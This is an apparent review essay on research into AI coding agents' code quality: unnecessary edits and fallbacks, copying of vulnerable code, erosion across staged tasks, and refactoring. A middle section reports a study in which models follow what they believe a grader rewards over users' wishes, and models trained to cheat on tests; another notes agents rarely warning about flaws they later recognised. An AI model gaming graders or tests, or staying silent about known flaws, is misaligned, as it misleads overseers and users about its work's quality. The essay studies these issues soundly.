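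| Model | Passed, plain request | Excess, plain request | Passed, with clause | Excess, with clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 88.0% | 0.082 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 77.0% | 0.210 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 83.5% | 0.157 |

Training on tests evidently doesn't make bulky code inevitable. Anthropic presumably trains its models on tests as its competitors do, yet GPT-5.5's excess is more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. The difference may arise because Anthropic penalises extra code, uses different ratings or chooses different training tasks. Hidden product instructions probably aren't the whole cause either, because Zhu, Lim and Kan called the models directly with their own short instructions.

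Willison doubted that the problem was still current when an earlier version of the study was discussed on Hacker News, in *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary*. He wrote that he had not seen it in Claude Code or Codex "in quite a while" and pointed out that the study's prompts were eight months old. The low figure for Opus 4.7 fits his experience of Claude Code, but the figure for GPT-5.5 does not fit his experience of Codex, unless the instructions that Codex adds make the model edit less.

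#### How much of the excess was error handling

Zhu, Lim and Kan had GPT-5.5 label what five leading models had added in the 530 passing repairs with the highest excess, about 6 percent of all passing repairs. In 64.2 percent of these, the model had added broad checks, validation or fallbacks. In 63.2 percent, it had solved the task from scratch instead of repairing the code, and many repairs did both. A second round of labelling covered all 8,195 passing repairs, and its results imply that about a quarter contained such defences.

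The labels give some support to the rival explanations. In 23.6 percent of the extreme cases, the model had polished a chart or a report. Test scores give a model no reason to do that, but raters might like it and published examples often include it. The largest rewrites came from small faults where the code selected the wrong part of a list. The models usually fixed these faults, so difficulty doesn't explain the size of the rewrites. Zhu, Lim and Kan think the model can take such a fault as a sign that the function lacks checks, and then treat the rest of the code as suspect. That fits the explanation that the model cannot tell which inputs can occur.

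#### What the added clause reveals

Across 50 combinations of model and setting, the clause reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131. The clause contains no information about which inputs can occur, although it hints that the existing code is mostly sound. So at least part of the excess comes from how models interpret the task. Zhu, Lim and Kan suggest that models behave as if they had been asked for robust code when they were asked for a repair.

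The clause also raised the pass rate by an average of 2.3 percentage points across the 50 settings, with increases in 40 of them. Models therefore passed slightly more tests when they wrote less extra code, whereas the usual explanation assumes that extra code helps them pass. This doesn't refute the explanation, because a fallback has few failures to catch in a repair to a ten-line function, and the models may have learned to write extra code on larger tasks or when their drafts crashed more often. But the 3-point gain in the example is an assumption that may be false for many kinds of task.

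### Training a model to make smaller repairs

Zhu, Lim and Kan also tried to remove the habit by training Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on about 4,100 programs with deliberate faults. They then tested the model on kinds of fault that had not appeared in training.

Teaching the model to copy the smallest repairs worked badly. It fixed 93.2 percent of programs with familiar faults but only 45.8 percent of those with new ones, and its score on a general coding benchmark fell from 32.6 to 17.7 percent. Two other methods trained the model on its own attempts, favouring those with the smallest changes. These models fixed 78.0 and 78.7 percent of the programs with new faults, with an excess of 0.107 and 0.092 respectively. Reinforcement learning fixed a similar share, 78.2 percent, with an excess of only 0.050, and was the only method that did not reduce the general coding score. The effect of the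 training also carried over to real Java bugs, where the excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 and the pass rate hardly changed, though it was only about 7 percent.

The reward worked much like the penalty in the example. A failed repair scored −0.2, and a passing repair scored 0.1 minus its excess. A passing repair with an excess of 0.35 therefore scored −0.25, which is worse than failing. A model rewarded only for passing tests had an excess of 0.189 and fixed 73.5 percent of the programs. With the penalty, the excess was nearly three-quarters lower, and the model fixed slightly more programs.

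This is good evidence that penalising extra code changes what a model learns, but weaker evidence that training on tests caused the excess error handling. The comparison of rewards leaves out the untrained model, so we cannot tell whether the tests-only reward made its repairs bulkier or left them as they were. Zhu, Lim and Kan also penalised the size of the change and did not count fallbacks before and after training. The choice of penalty mattered too, since the model's repairs became more complex when they added a penalty for complexity.

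A lab could settle the question by training copies of one model on the same tasks with three different rewards. The first would score only whether the tests pass, and the second would also penalize extra code. The third would cause failures on purpose, such as an unreachable database, and fail any program that hid them. If the first copy wrote no more fallbacks after training than before, the usual explanation, that training on tests causes the excess error handling, would be wrong. Labs could get part of the answer without any new training by counting the fallbacks in code written by saved versions of their existing models.

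### Whether models write fallbacks to please a grader

Models might also add error handling because they expect the grader, the automatic process that scores their attempts, to reward it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested how far models follow what they believe a grader rewards. Error handling was one of the three styles it used. A model could write try-except blocks (Python's version of try-catch) that return a fallback, or code that stops when something is wrong.

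Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described an OpenAI grader that favours try-except and users who prefer code that stops on an error. For the other, they reversed the two preferences. If the first copy writes more try-except blocks than the second, it is following the grader over the users. The researchers repeated this with OpenAI's leadership and with EU law in place of the users.

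The team applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over the three styles and 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader more than the earlier ones. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed much less between versions. The team also tested two models that had learned to cheat on tests through training by Redwood Research. On short Python tasks, both followed the grader more than the original models did, including when try-except was measured alone. On another test, one of them, a version of Kimi K2.5, almost never wrote try-except, regardless of the documents' content.

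So a model's beliefs about grading can change how much error handling it writes. But the documents were fictional, and Højmark and colleagues chose error handling because they saw it as a matter of style with no right answer. They did not show that real graders favour try-except, or that o3 expected them to before reading the documents.

A side measurement in the same study tests the usual explanation more directly. Before using the documents, the team recorded how often each of four saved versions of o3 wrote try-except on the short Python tasks. If training on tests teaches the model to add fallbacks, the rate should rise over the course of training. It stayed about the same across all four versions, near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because o3 could have picked up the habit before the first saved version, and short tasks offer few crashes to avoid.

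### Changing too much and preserving too much

Zhu, Lim and Kan found that models rewrite code that works. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* makes the opposite complaint, that the agent changed too little and left a bad design in place. The two are partly compatible, because a model can add 60 lines to one function without changing the program's overall design. But many of the repairs were real rewrites, in which the models solved the task from scratch.

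Training on test results could explain both habits, because rewriting a ten-line function is much less likely to break something than a redesign in a large codebase. Suppose each function that an agent changes has a 1 percent chance of breaking an existing test. A patch to one function then passes 99 percent of the time, while a redesign that touches 40 functions passes only 67 percent of the time. Pass-or-fail training would therefore discourage the redesign but not the needless rewrite.

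The other explanations can also account for both habits, so finding the two together is no reason to prefer one explanation. People publish over-careful tutorials as well as hasty patches, and a model could have learned from each. A model without information about which inputs can occur adds a check to be safe, and it keeps old code when it has no information about why the code is there.

It does matter for the remedy. A penalty on the size of a change would discourage needless checks, but it would also discourage an agent from moving the print shop's discount rules into a table. To reward that kind of redesign, a lab would have to score how easily the next few discounts can be added.

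## Does bad code in a repository lead agents to write more of it?

Some developers complain that agents extend poor designs because they treat whatever code they find as a precedent. Testing this requires giving an agent the same task in two codebases that differ only in the quality of the existing code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2026) reports such a test using vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit. An automated attack can show whether new code has a particular vulnerability, whereas engineers often disagree about whether a design is poor.

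### Older models also copied flaws

Researchers first saw this in code completion, where a model continues code that somebody has started. In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a completion model whose name it later reused for its agent. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Codex wrote more bugs when the code before it contained subtle ones, such as a single mistyped character, even when the instructions asked for correct code. The paper called this misalignment because the model was able to write better code. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) found that adding a secure or a vulnerable example function changed how secure GitHub Copilot's completions were.

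*Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger Codex models showed a wider gap in quality between the code they wrote from buggy starting code and from clean starting code. It suggests that the models were imitating published code, in which buggy code is likely to be followed by more of it.

Later studies found the same weakness in other tools. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), models passed less than 5 percent of tests when the code they had to continue contained a potential bug, and did better with no starting code. *Comment Traps* (2025) found that Copilot and another assistant, Cursor, wrote more defective code when a file contained defective code that a developer had disabled by turning it into a comment. Telling the assistants to ignore the disabled code reduced the defects by at most 21.84 percent.

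Models can also reproduce bugs without seeing them in the surrounding code. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 completed a function with the same bug the project's developers had once written. The model may have memorised the bug in training, in which case clean surrounding code would not have prevented it.

In most of these studies, the researchers chose what the model saw. An agent searches a codebase and picks its own examples, so it could in principle pick better ones.

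### New web programs beside flawed ones

In one half of the experiment, Sun and colleagues asked agents to write the server side of a small web application, such as a service that stores text templates. They used 24 applications, each in four programming languages, for a total of 96 tasks. The agent worked either with no other programs present or in a folder that already held up to five similar, finished ones. It did not need these programs for its task, and the request did not mention them.

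Each neighbour had a secure and an insecure version, and both worked correctly. The researchers made them by adding or removing small patches, each fixing one kind of vulnerability. They chose neighbours that could have at least one of the same kinds of vulnerability as the new program.

An attempt succeeded only if the new program passed every test of its behaviour and withstood every attack in the task's set. The researchers measured the share of attempts that succeeded, which covers correctness and security together. The difference between the success rates with secure and insecure existing code shows how much that code matters.

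Three models made three attempts at each task in each condition. The table shows how many percentage points each model's score changed from when it worked alone. The gain for Claude Opus 5 and the loss for GPT-5.6 Sol were calculated from the published averages and gaps.

| Model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
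| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

Sun and colleagues mostly write these differences with a percent sign, but they are percentage points, not relative changes.

The average loss of 3.4 points is weak evidence by itself. Each model made 288 attempts per condition, so Opus 5's loss amounts to six attempts. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the average loss would be up to 2.4 points. The 7.8-point gap between secure and insecure neighbours is more convincing. All three models also did better beside secure neighbours than alone, which shows that good code leads agents to write more good code.

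### Missing code in real projects

The other half used real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the smart card software OpenSC. Each task was based on a memory-safety vulnerability, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. The researchers cut out the code around the vulnerability and asked the agent to write it again from a short description that did not mention any danger.

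Each project contained similar code elsewhere. The researchers prepared two versions of each project that differed only in whether that code was secure. They compiled the agent's work and ran it on an input known to crash the vulnerable program. Beforehand, they checked that their edits did not determine the result. The program crashed in both versions with the old vulnerable code in place, and in neither with the developers' own fix.

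In these tasks, "correct" meant only that the project compiled. An attempt that did the wrong thing would still count as a success if it compiled and ran without crashing, so the score mainly measures security.

In one pair of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had to complete a function that prepares a file on one type of smart card. Both times, it found the equivalent function for another type of card and copied the logic. In the secure project, that function first checked that there was enough room for the data, so the copy did too, and it survived the attack. In the insecure project, both the original and the copy lacked the check, and the program crashed. The agent does not seem to have been any more careful in the secure run, where it said it was "applying that block verbatim".

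All five models tested did worse when the surrounding code was insecure, with drops of 25 to 49 percentage points and an average drop of 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91 percent of attempts to 42 percent. Each model made 100 attempts in each version, so chance is very unlikely to explain gaps this large, although the 20 pairs of tasks come from only five projects.

The models may have seen these public projects in training. GLM 5.3's reasoning mentioned remembering the original code in 64 percent of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the original in half of its attempts but failed because it had no network access. But memory can't easily explain the gap, because a model would remember the same code whichever version of the project it worked on.

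### Why the gap was larger in real projects

The 35.4-point difference in the C and C++ tasks corresponds to the 7.8-point difference in the web tasks, not the 3.4-point one, because both compare secure with insecure surrounding code. The C and C++ tasks have no version without surrounding code, since an agent can't fill in part of a project without the rest of it. The results therefore can't show how much of the 35.4 points comes from bad examples doing harm and how much from good examples helping.

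A more than fourfold difference remains. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the agents having to read surrounding code in the C and C++ tasks, which they did not have to do in the web tasks.

The researchers' choice of tasks probably matters too. They picked C and C++ tasks that had similar code elsewhere in the project, and the attack targeted the one vulnerability that an agent could copy from that code. An automated search found similar code for 253 of 804 candidate vulnerabilities, so there may be no such code to copy in many everyday tasks.

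A web program also had to pass many tests unrelated to its neighbours, and an attempt that fails one of those tests fails whether or not the neighbours are insecure. If half of all attempts fail for unrelated reasons and insecure neighbours spoil a tenth of the rest, the score falls by only 5 points. Models have also probably seen the standard defences for web programs in many tutorials, while a check in a C function often depends on the details of one project.

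The print shop's discounts are more like the C and C++ tasks. An agent has to read the existing rules to add a discount, and those rules are the obvious thing to copy.

### Agents copied the flaws that fitted the task

Sun and colleagues found that neighbouring code had little effect in the web tasks if its vulnerabilities could not occur in the new program, even when they told the agents to follow its style. The small changes went in different directions for different models. If models simply matched the quality of the code around them, as *Inverse Scaling* suggested, any bad code should have made their work worse.

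They also made neighbouring code insecure in one way and secure in every other. Agents then introduced more vulnerabilities, mostly of that kind. So the agents seem to have looked for a usable example and copied its faults, rather than concluding that the project had low standards. If the same holds for design, a messy discount rule could lead an agent to write worse discount rules, but a messy export script would not.

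When the researchers asked agents to follow the existing style, five neighbouring examples changed the results more than one did, for better and for worse. This fits the developers' account of how a patch becomes a precedent, with each copy making the pattern look more deliberate.

### Instructions changed how much agents copied

The researchers tried adding three instructions to the tasks. One told agents to explore the existing code and "follow the same structure and code style". Another told them to be careful with existing code and not bring in bugs from it. The third asked for good security practice without mentioning existing code.

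Asking models to match the style of the surrounding code strengthened the effect of both good and bad examples. In the web tasks, it increased GLM 5.3's loss when the surrounding code was insecure from 4.5 to 9 points. In the C and C++ tasks, it widened the gap for every model, to between 39 and 55 points. Many engineers would give this instruction because reviewers want new code to fit the rest of the system.

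The effect of the warning about bugs varied by model in the web tasks. Compared with no instruction, it eliminated Opus 5's loss when the neighbouring code was insecure, reduced GLM 5.3's and left GPT-5.6 Sol's unchanged. Agents given the warning also gained less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the style. Sun and colleagues conclude that the warning makes agents rely less on existing code in general but doesn't help them tell good code from bad.

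Asking for security substantially improved the web programs that agents wrote without existing code around them. Agents that were also told to follow the style still did worse next to insecure code, but the difference was smaller than before. In the C and C++ tasks, the warning and the security request each narrowed the gap between secure and insecure projects for every model, but it was still 11 to 32 points. With the security request, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all 100 attempts in secure projects and in 68 in insecure ones.

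### Agents recognised flaws they had just written

When an attempt at a C or C++ task contained the vulnerability, the researchers made two copies of the conversation. In one, they asked the agent to review its work and say whether it contained any bugs. In the other, they asked why it had written the code that way. They did this with three models and counted a review as successful only if it named the specific vulnerability.

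| Model | Named the vulnerability on review | Said it had followed similar vulnerable code | Warned about it without being asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |
| Average | 69.9% | 76.5% | 3.9% |

The first two columns cover at most 60 attempts per model, and the warnings come from a somewhat larger set.

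KatanaLarp had also found that models could explain flaws they had not raised, but only after questions that revealed much of the answer. Asking whether code contains any bugs reveals far less, but it still hints that something is wrong, and the researchers asked this only about vulnerable code. The figures therefore don't show how often these agents would have reported the same bug in sound code.

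Sun and colleagues suggest that agents can put consistency with the existing code ahead of security. This could mean that an agent notices the danger and copies the code anyway, or copies it without looking for danger. An agent that had noticed would have good reason to mention the danger in its final message, but the agents rarely did, which makes it more likely that they never checked. A person who copies a colleague's function may also miss a bug that she would find if asked to look for one.

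The effect of asking for good security practice supports this reading. Even without mention of the particular vulnerability, the request raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in insecure projects from 42 to 68 percent. So in roughly a quarter of attempts, the model could write secure code from what it already knew and the project's contents, but did so only when asked to think about security.

### Whether to believe an agent's explanation

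When an agent says that it followed existing code, it may be reporting the real cause or only a plausible one. The agents could still see the whole run when they answered, including the similar code they had opened. An agent can infer from that record that it copied something, as an outside reader could, even if it would have left out the check anyway.

The experiment provides an independent check on the explanations because it changes the example code. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 58 of 100 attempts in insecure projects and 9 in secure ones, so replacing the bad examples with good ones removed 49 of the 58 failures, or 84 percent. This model was not among the three asked for explanations, but the figure is close to the 76.5 percent of explanations that mentioned similar vulnerable code, so the explanations seem to be about right on average.

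The agents' explanations could still be wrong in individual cases. An agent that always said it followed the surrounding code would often be right in this experiment, even if it had no information about how it made its choices. Researchers could check whether an agent that attributed a vulnerability to an existing function still wrote the vulnerability on the same task when that function was secure. They could also ask the agents to explain their secure code.

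A team that wants to know where a flaw came from should therefore treat the agent's answer as a lead to check. The team can quickly see which files the agent opened and compare their code with what the agent wrote, without relying on the agent's explanation.

### Would the flaws keep spreading?

Sun and colleagues warn that every copied vulnerability can become an example for later agents, so security steadily gets worse. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites an analysis of AI-written changes in thousands of GitHub projects, which found that a substantial share of the problems introduced by those changes were still in the latest version, where later agents could copy them. But the ETH experiment covers only one round of copying, so it doesn't show whether security keeps getting worse.

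GPT-5.6 Sol's results allow a rough guess about further rounds. Suppose that every new function follows one similar function, picked at random from those already in the project, and that a share *s* of them are secure. The chance that the new function is secure is then

0.91 × *s* + 0.42 × (1 − *s*).

This equals *s* when *s* is about 0.82. If all the similar functions in a project were secure, the project would slowly get worse until about 82 percent of them were secure. A project full of vulnerable ones would improve to the same level, because the model often writes secure code even after a bad example. When the model is asked to follow good security practice, the two figures become 1.00 and 0.68, and the vulnerable share would keep shrinking towards zero.

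The guess assumes that the effect of mixed examples falls between the effects of all-good and all-bad ones, which nobody has measured. It also applies only to code where this kind of vulnerability is possible. But it shows that copying alone doesn't have to make a codebase worse indefinitely. The outcome depends on how good the codebase is at the start and how often agents correct the bad code they find. Teams therefore have a reason to fix bad examples before agents copy them.

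### From security flaws to poor design

The experiment confirms an important part of the developers' explanation, that agents copy patterns from existing code even when the patterns are bad. It is less clear how strongly this applies to design. The vulnerabilities were usually small and local, such as a missing check, and an agent could copy one along with a few lines of code. A poor design, like the print shop's chain of discounts, often involves many files and can't be traced to a missing line.

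Copying a design is also often the right decision, as it may be with the fourth discount, whereas nobody wants a second copy of a vulnerability. Agents could copy designs even more readily than vulnerabilities, because their users normally want consistent code. Their knowledge is also less useful for judging designs. They recognised most of the vulnerabilities on review, but they can't tell from the code alone whether the shop will want ten more discounts.

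Some evidence comes from experiments in which agents continued earlier work. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that wrote faulty code for one task, reused the same logic in the next and failed both. It solved the second task when it started from the developers' code instead. However, the fault, like most of the problems in that study, was a bug rather than poor design.

Patel and colleagues studied failures in which an agent's earlier code had changed how a program checked its input or handled errors. As judged by a language model, the next agent left the changed behaviour alone in 85.9 percent of cases and rewrote the function in only 6.9 percent. This resembles the claim in *Chesterton's Thicket* that agents keep whatever they find. But nobody had asked these agents to change the code, and leaving it alone is different from writing more like it.

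Trivedi and Schmitt came closest to testing design directly with their cleaner and messier versions of the same codebases. But they did not run their code analyser on what Claude Code wrote, so they say they can't tell whether clean code leads to more clean code. Analysing only the lines the agent added could answer that, because it would exclude the existing mess. If messy surroundings lead agents to write messier code, the added lines should contain more duplicated logic and overlong functions in the messier versions. The six control tasks, set in places where the two versions were identical, should show little difference.

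## Do agents redesign when requirements grow?

After a few tasks, much of the code that an agent reads is its own. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with this. It has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it gets a description of new features and adds them to its program.

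In one problem, the agent builds a code search tool that at first only has to find exact text and simple patterns in Python files. The next four checkpoints add, in order, two more programming languages, searches that follow the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and three more languages. If the agent built its first version around Python, it has to patch that version in many places or restructure it so that each language is a separate part.

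The descriptions cover only the program's external behavior, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints, so the agent chooses the functions and files. It never sees the tests. It starts every checkpoint with a fresh context, so it can learn about its earlier decisions only from the code. Fifteen models did the tasks, all in Python. Their instructions were to solve the specification completely, followed by "That is all you need to do". The instructions did not mention maintainability or later requirements.

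### Measuring complexity and repetition

The benchmark relies on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. In simple code, this is one plus the number of points where the program chooses between two ways to continue. This function has two if-statements, so its complexity is 3:

```
def discount(total, years):
    percent = 0
    if total > 1000: percent += 5
    if years > 5: percent += 3
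    return percent
```

If the print shop adds one if-statement per discount, the function reaches a complexity of 11 with the tenth discount. Orlanski and colleagues treat anything above 10 as high. They give each function a "mass", which is

complexity × √(number of lines),

and define erosion as the share of the program's total mass that sits in high-complexity functions.

Suppose the ten-discount function has 25 lines, so its mass is 11 × 5 = 55. The program also has five other functions, each with nine lines and a complexity of 3. Each of these has a mass of 9, and together they have a mass of 45. Erosion is 55 / 100, or 0.55. With nine discounts, erosion would be 0, because no function would be above the limit. Such jumps matter less in a program with hundreds of functions. The measure also treats a long, plain list of alternatives the same as tangled logic, even though the list is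 easy to read.

Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. The researchers based these patterns on verbose code they had seen, general advice about good code, and common complaints on social media.

### Complexity collected in a few functions

Erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of functions with a complexity of 10 or more rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0. The rise in verbosity came almost entirely from copying, since duplicated code grew by 96 percent while the wasteful patterns became only 0.3 percent denser.

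No agent passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, fully passing 14.8 percent of checkpoints. This standard is harsh because a program must also pass all the tests from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. When those earlier tests are left out, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 percent of checkpoints.

In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a program that manages several kinds of record through typed commands. The program's main function, which runs first and determines what to call next, grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. Its complexity rose at every checkpoint, from 13 to 92.

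The first version used a standard Python library to read the options a user types, such as the data folder. By the eighth checkpoint, Opus had replaced the library with its own loop. A user can put either a space or an equals sign between an option and its value, and the loop has a separate branch for each form of each option, so seven options take fourteen nearly identical branches. Opus never wrote a shared helper function that could have handled them all.

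Opus did rethink this part of the program, but made it worse. It may have had a reason to drop the library, since the first version passed along everything after the command without checking for options, but that would not explain the fourteen branches.

Gabe Orlanski's post *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, about an earlier, 20-problem version of the benchmark, gives an example of copying. While building a digital circuit simulator, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a 65-line function at the third checkpoint to read numbers in several formats. When the fourth checkpoint introduced digits whose value is unknown, Opus copied the function, changed the copy slightly and renamed it. It never changed either function again, while the program grew to 5,204 lines in a single file.

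Orlanski thinks that one function with a setting for unknown digits would have saved more than 60 lines. Merging the two functions would have taken some care, since they return different information and other code already used the first. Opus also copied the 150 lines that calculate a circuit's output.

The same model made a better choice in the code-search problem. When the third checkpoint added searches by structure, Opus 4.5 put the new logic in a separate component and added one branch to call it. GPT-5.2-Codex added to an existing function, which grew to more than 140 lines. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max wrote code to build a search result in four places, so anyone changing the result format would have to update all four.

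### How human projects compare

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 human-run Python projects, from hobby code to major frameworks. The projects' average erosion was 0.34, half the agents' 0.68, and their average verbosity was 0.19, compared with 0.44 for agents. Fame made little difference, though the best-known projects were slightly more eroded than the hobby projects.

The verbosity comparison is biased against agents because the researchers designed its checks for wasteful patterns to catch habits they had seen in agents' code. A high score can also reflect a deliberate choice. Hugging Face's transformers library scores 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because its developers keep a separate file for each family of models and repeat code across those files.

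To compare trends, the researchers sampled up to 30 commits from each human project's history. Erosion rose in 53 percent of the human projects and 77 percent of agents' runs. The difference was much smaller for verbosity, which rose in 68 percent of human projects and 75.5 percent of agents' runs. Agents' erosion also grew five times as fast per step, but the steps are hard to compare because an agent's step is one set of new features, while the gap between two sampled commits might contain a week's work or a year's.

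Most of the gap in erosion between agents' programs and the average human project must already exist at the first checkpoint, before any requirement has changed. The gap is 0.34, but agents' erosion rose by only 0.026 per checkpoint, or about 0.12 over a problem of average length.

### Newer models and other prompts

The benchmark covers several generations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table gives the share of checkpoints that each model fully passed and its average erosion and verbosity.

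| Model | Fully passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Human projects | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

OpenAI's models improved a lot from version to version and Anthropic's did not, so more capable models don't automatically write better code.

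The two models ranked in the opposite order in Zhu, Lim and Kan's test of small repairs, where GPT-5.5 made far more unnecessary changes than Opus 4.7. A model that avoids changing existing code makes small, tidy repairs, but it may also leave a poor structure in place as a program grows. Two models are too few to establish this trade-off.

These results date from May 2026. In September, *Dex Horthy*, the Agentic AI Foundation's interview with the founder of the developer-tools company HumanLayer, reported a small test of newer models. On six problems with 30 checkpoints, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol each fully passed ten checkpoints, and two runs of the open model Kimi K3 passed eight and seven. Horthy says every model accumulated defects as the problems went on, but that the sample is too small to be conclusive. The interview gives no erosion scores, so it is unclear whether the newer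 models' code was better structured.

Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three OpenAI models. The first listed habits to avoid, including unusual defensive checks, long chains of if-statements and oversized functions. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 with this prompt, well below the average for human projects. The second asked the agent to plan first and refactor at the end, and GPT-5.5's erosion fell to 0.29. The agents can evidently write much less eroded code than they do by default. But the first prompt named some of the things the benchmark measures. GPT-5.5 also fully passed only 9.2 percent of checkpoints with that prompt.

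With both prompts, the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, except for GPT-5.4's, which improved with the list of habits. That prompt was a poor test of whether agents will redesign on request. From the second checkpoint on, it included the instruction to "focus only on adding in the new features/changes", and an agent that followed it would have left its earlier structure alone.

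### More features or a failure to rethink?

Some of the added complexity was unavoidable because the programs had to do more at every checkpoint. The average problem has 5.4 checkpoints. If each checkpoint had added as many complex functions as the first, the average number of complex functions would have risen from 3.6 to about 20. It rose to 23.7, so most of the increase is to be expected when a program gains features and its author keeps writing in the same style.

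Erosion is better evidence of a failure to redesign. It is a share of the whole program, so it falls when an agent adds features in separate, simple functions. Growth in the most complex function is also evidence, since a program can gain features without that function becoming more complex. The new features also did not require the repetition in the forge and circuit programs.

The benchmark therefore supports the complaint that agents extend designs they should reconsider, but the count of complex functions overstates the effect. It includes functions that were already oversized at the first checkpoint, when the agent had no earlier design to reconsider.

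No developers attempted the same problems, so nobody knows how much erosion a person would have added. An easier comparison would be to give a model the complete final specification at once. If the resulting program was much less eroded than the one the model had built in stages, the difference would be a fair measure of the erosion caused by not redesigning. If the two were about equally eroded, the cause would be how the model writes code generally.

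Judging when an agent should have redesigned is also hard. An agent writing the first version of the search tool could not have known that five more languages would follow. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* argues that agents would make better design choices if they could see how people use a product and what they complain about. PostHog sells software that collects this information. By the fifth checkpoint of the search problem, though, the code itself contained a clue that more languages might follow, because the tool had already gained two languages once.

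The benchmark provides little evidence that erosion harms the agents themselves. Erosion had a correlation of −0.018 with the pass rate at the next checkpoint, while program length had a correlation of −0.212. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Later checkpoints cost about twice as much as the first, but length predicted cost much better than erosion did.

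This agrees with Trivedi and Schmitt, who found that Claude Code completed about as many tasks in messy code as in clean code. A person may well have more trouble finding a bug in a 240-line function, but the benchmark did not test that.

### What happens when agents refactor

A code smell is a feature of working code that often points to a design problem. Common examples are a very long function, two parts of a program that depend on each other, and a god class (one component that does too many jobs). A smell is a reason to look more closely, though sometimes the code turns out to be fine.

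*Agentic Refactoring* counted smells before and after 3,907 commits in which agents said they were refactoring Java code. The median change was zero, both for smells in the overall design and for smells in the detailed code. The averages fell by about 7 design smells and 33 detailed-code smells per commit, so a small number of commits removed a great many.

Many of these commits could not have removed a smell, since the agents' most common operation was renaming a variable. Clearer names help readers but do not affect what smell detectors report. Human developers also did poorly in an earlier study that the paper cites, where fewer than 10 percent of their refactorings removed smells and more than 30 percent introduced new ones.

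The reported reasons for refactoring differ more. Removing duplication was the purpose of only 1.1 percent of the agents' refactoring commits, compared with 13.7 percent of human refactoring. This fits the copying in SlopCodeBench. However, the human figure comes from earlier research on developers at Microsoft, while a language model inferred the agents' reasons from their commits. People may also have asked the agents for simple clean-ups. Codex wrote 89 percent of the commits in the study, so the results provide little evidence about other agents.

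*SmellBench* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can remove a code smell when someone points it out. One agent planted 294 smells in seven well-known Python libraries without breaking any tests. Other agents then tried to remove them. Each was told which files were involved and what kind of smell to look for, and sometimes which functions were involved.

The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Qwen Code harness, passed all the tests in 94 percent of cases but scored only 50 out of 100 for removing the smell. The libraries' original code scored 97. A language model gave these scores, and Lin and colleagues warn that its preferences may have affected them. Agents also had only 20 minutes per task, and many ran out of time. All the models date from 2025.

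Agents did worst on "shotgun surgery", a code smell in which a single change requires edits in many places. Repairing it involved 5.7 files on average, but Sonnet 4.5 changed only 2.7. Every model did well when the planted smell was an overly long function that it had to split back into smaller ones.

The main function that Opus 4.7 wrote for the forge problem needed that second kind of repair. Opus 4.7 is newer than the models in SmellBench, so it could very probably have split the function up on request. If so, it either failed to notice the problem or did not see fixing it as part of its job. When a poor design spans many files, an agent may fix only half of it even if it knows what is wrong, as Dave Anderson found with his nearly identical web pages.

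### Duplication and refactoring across many companies

GitClear, a company that sells code analytics, published a much broader analysis with the software company GitKraken in June 2026. It covers 623 million code changes made between 2023 and 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), which draws on an interview with GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, gives these results:

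- Refactoring, which GitClear measures by how often developers move existing code, fell by 70 percent.
- Duplication, meaning five or more meaningful lines in a row that repeat other code, rose by 81 percent.
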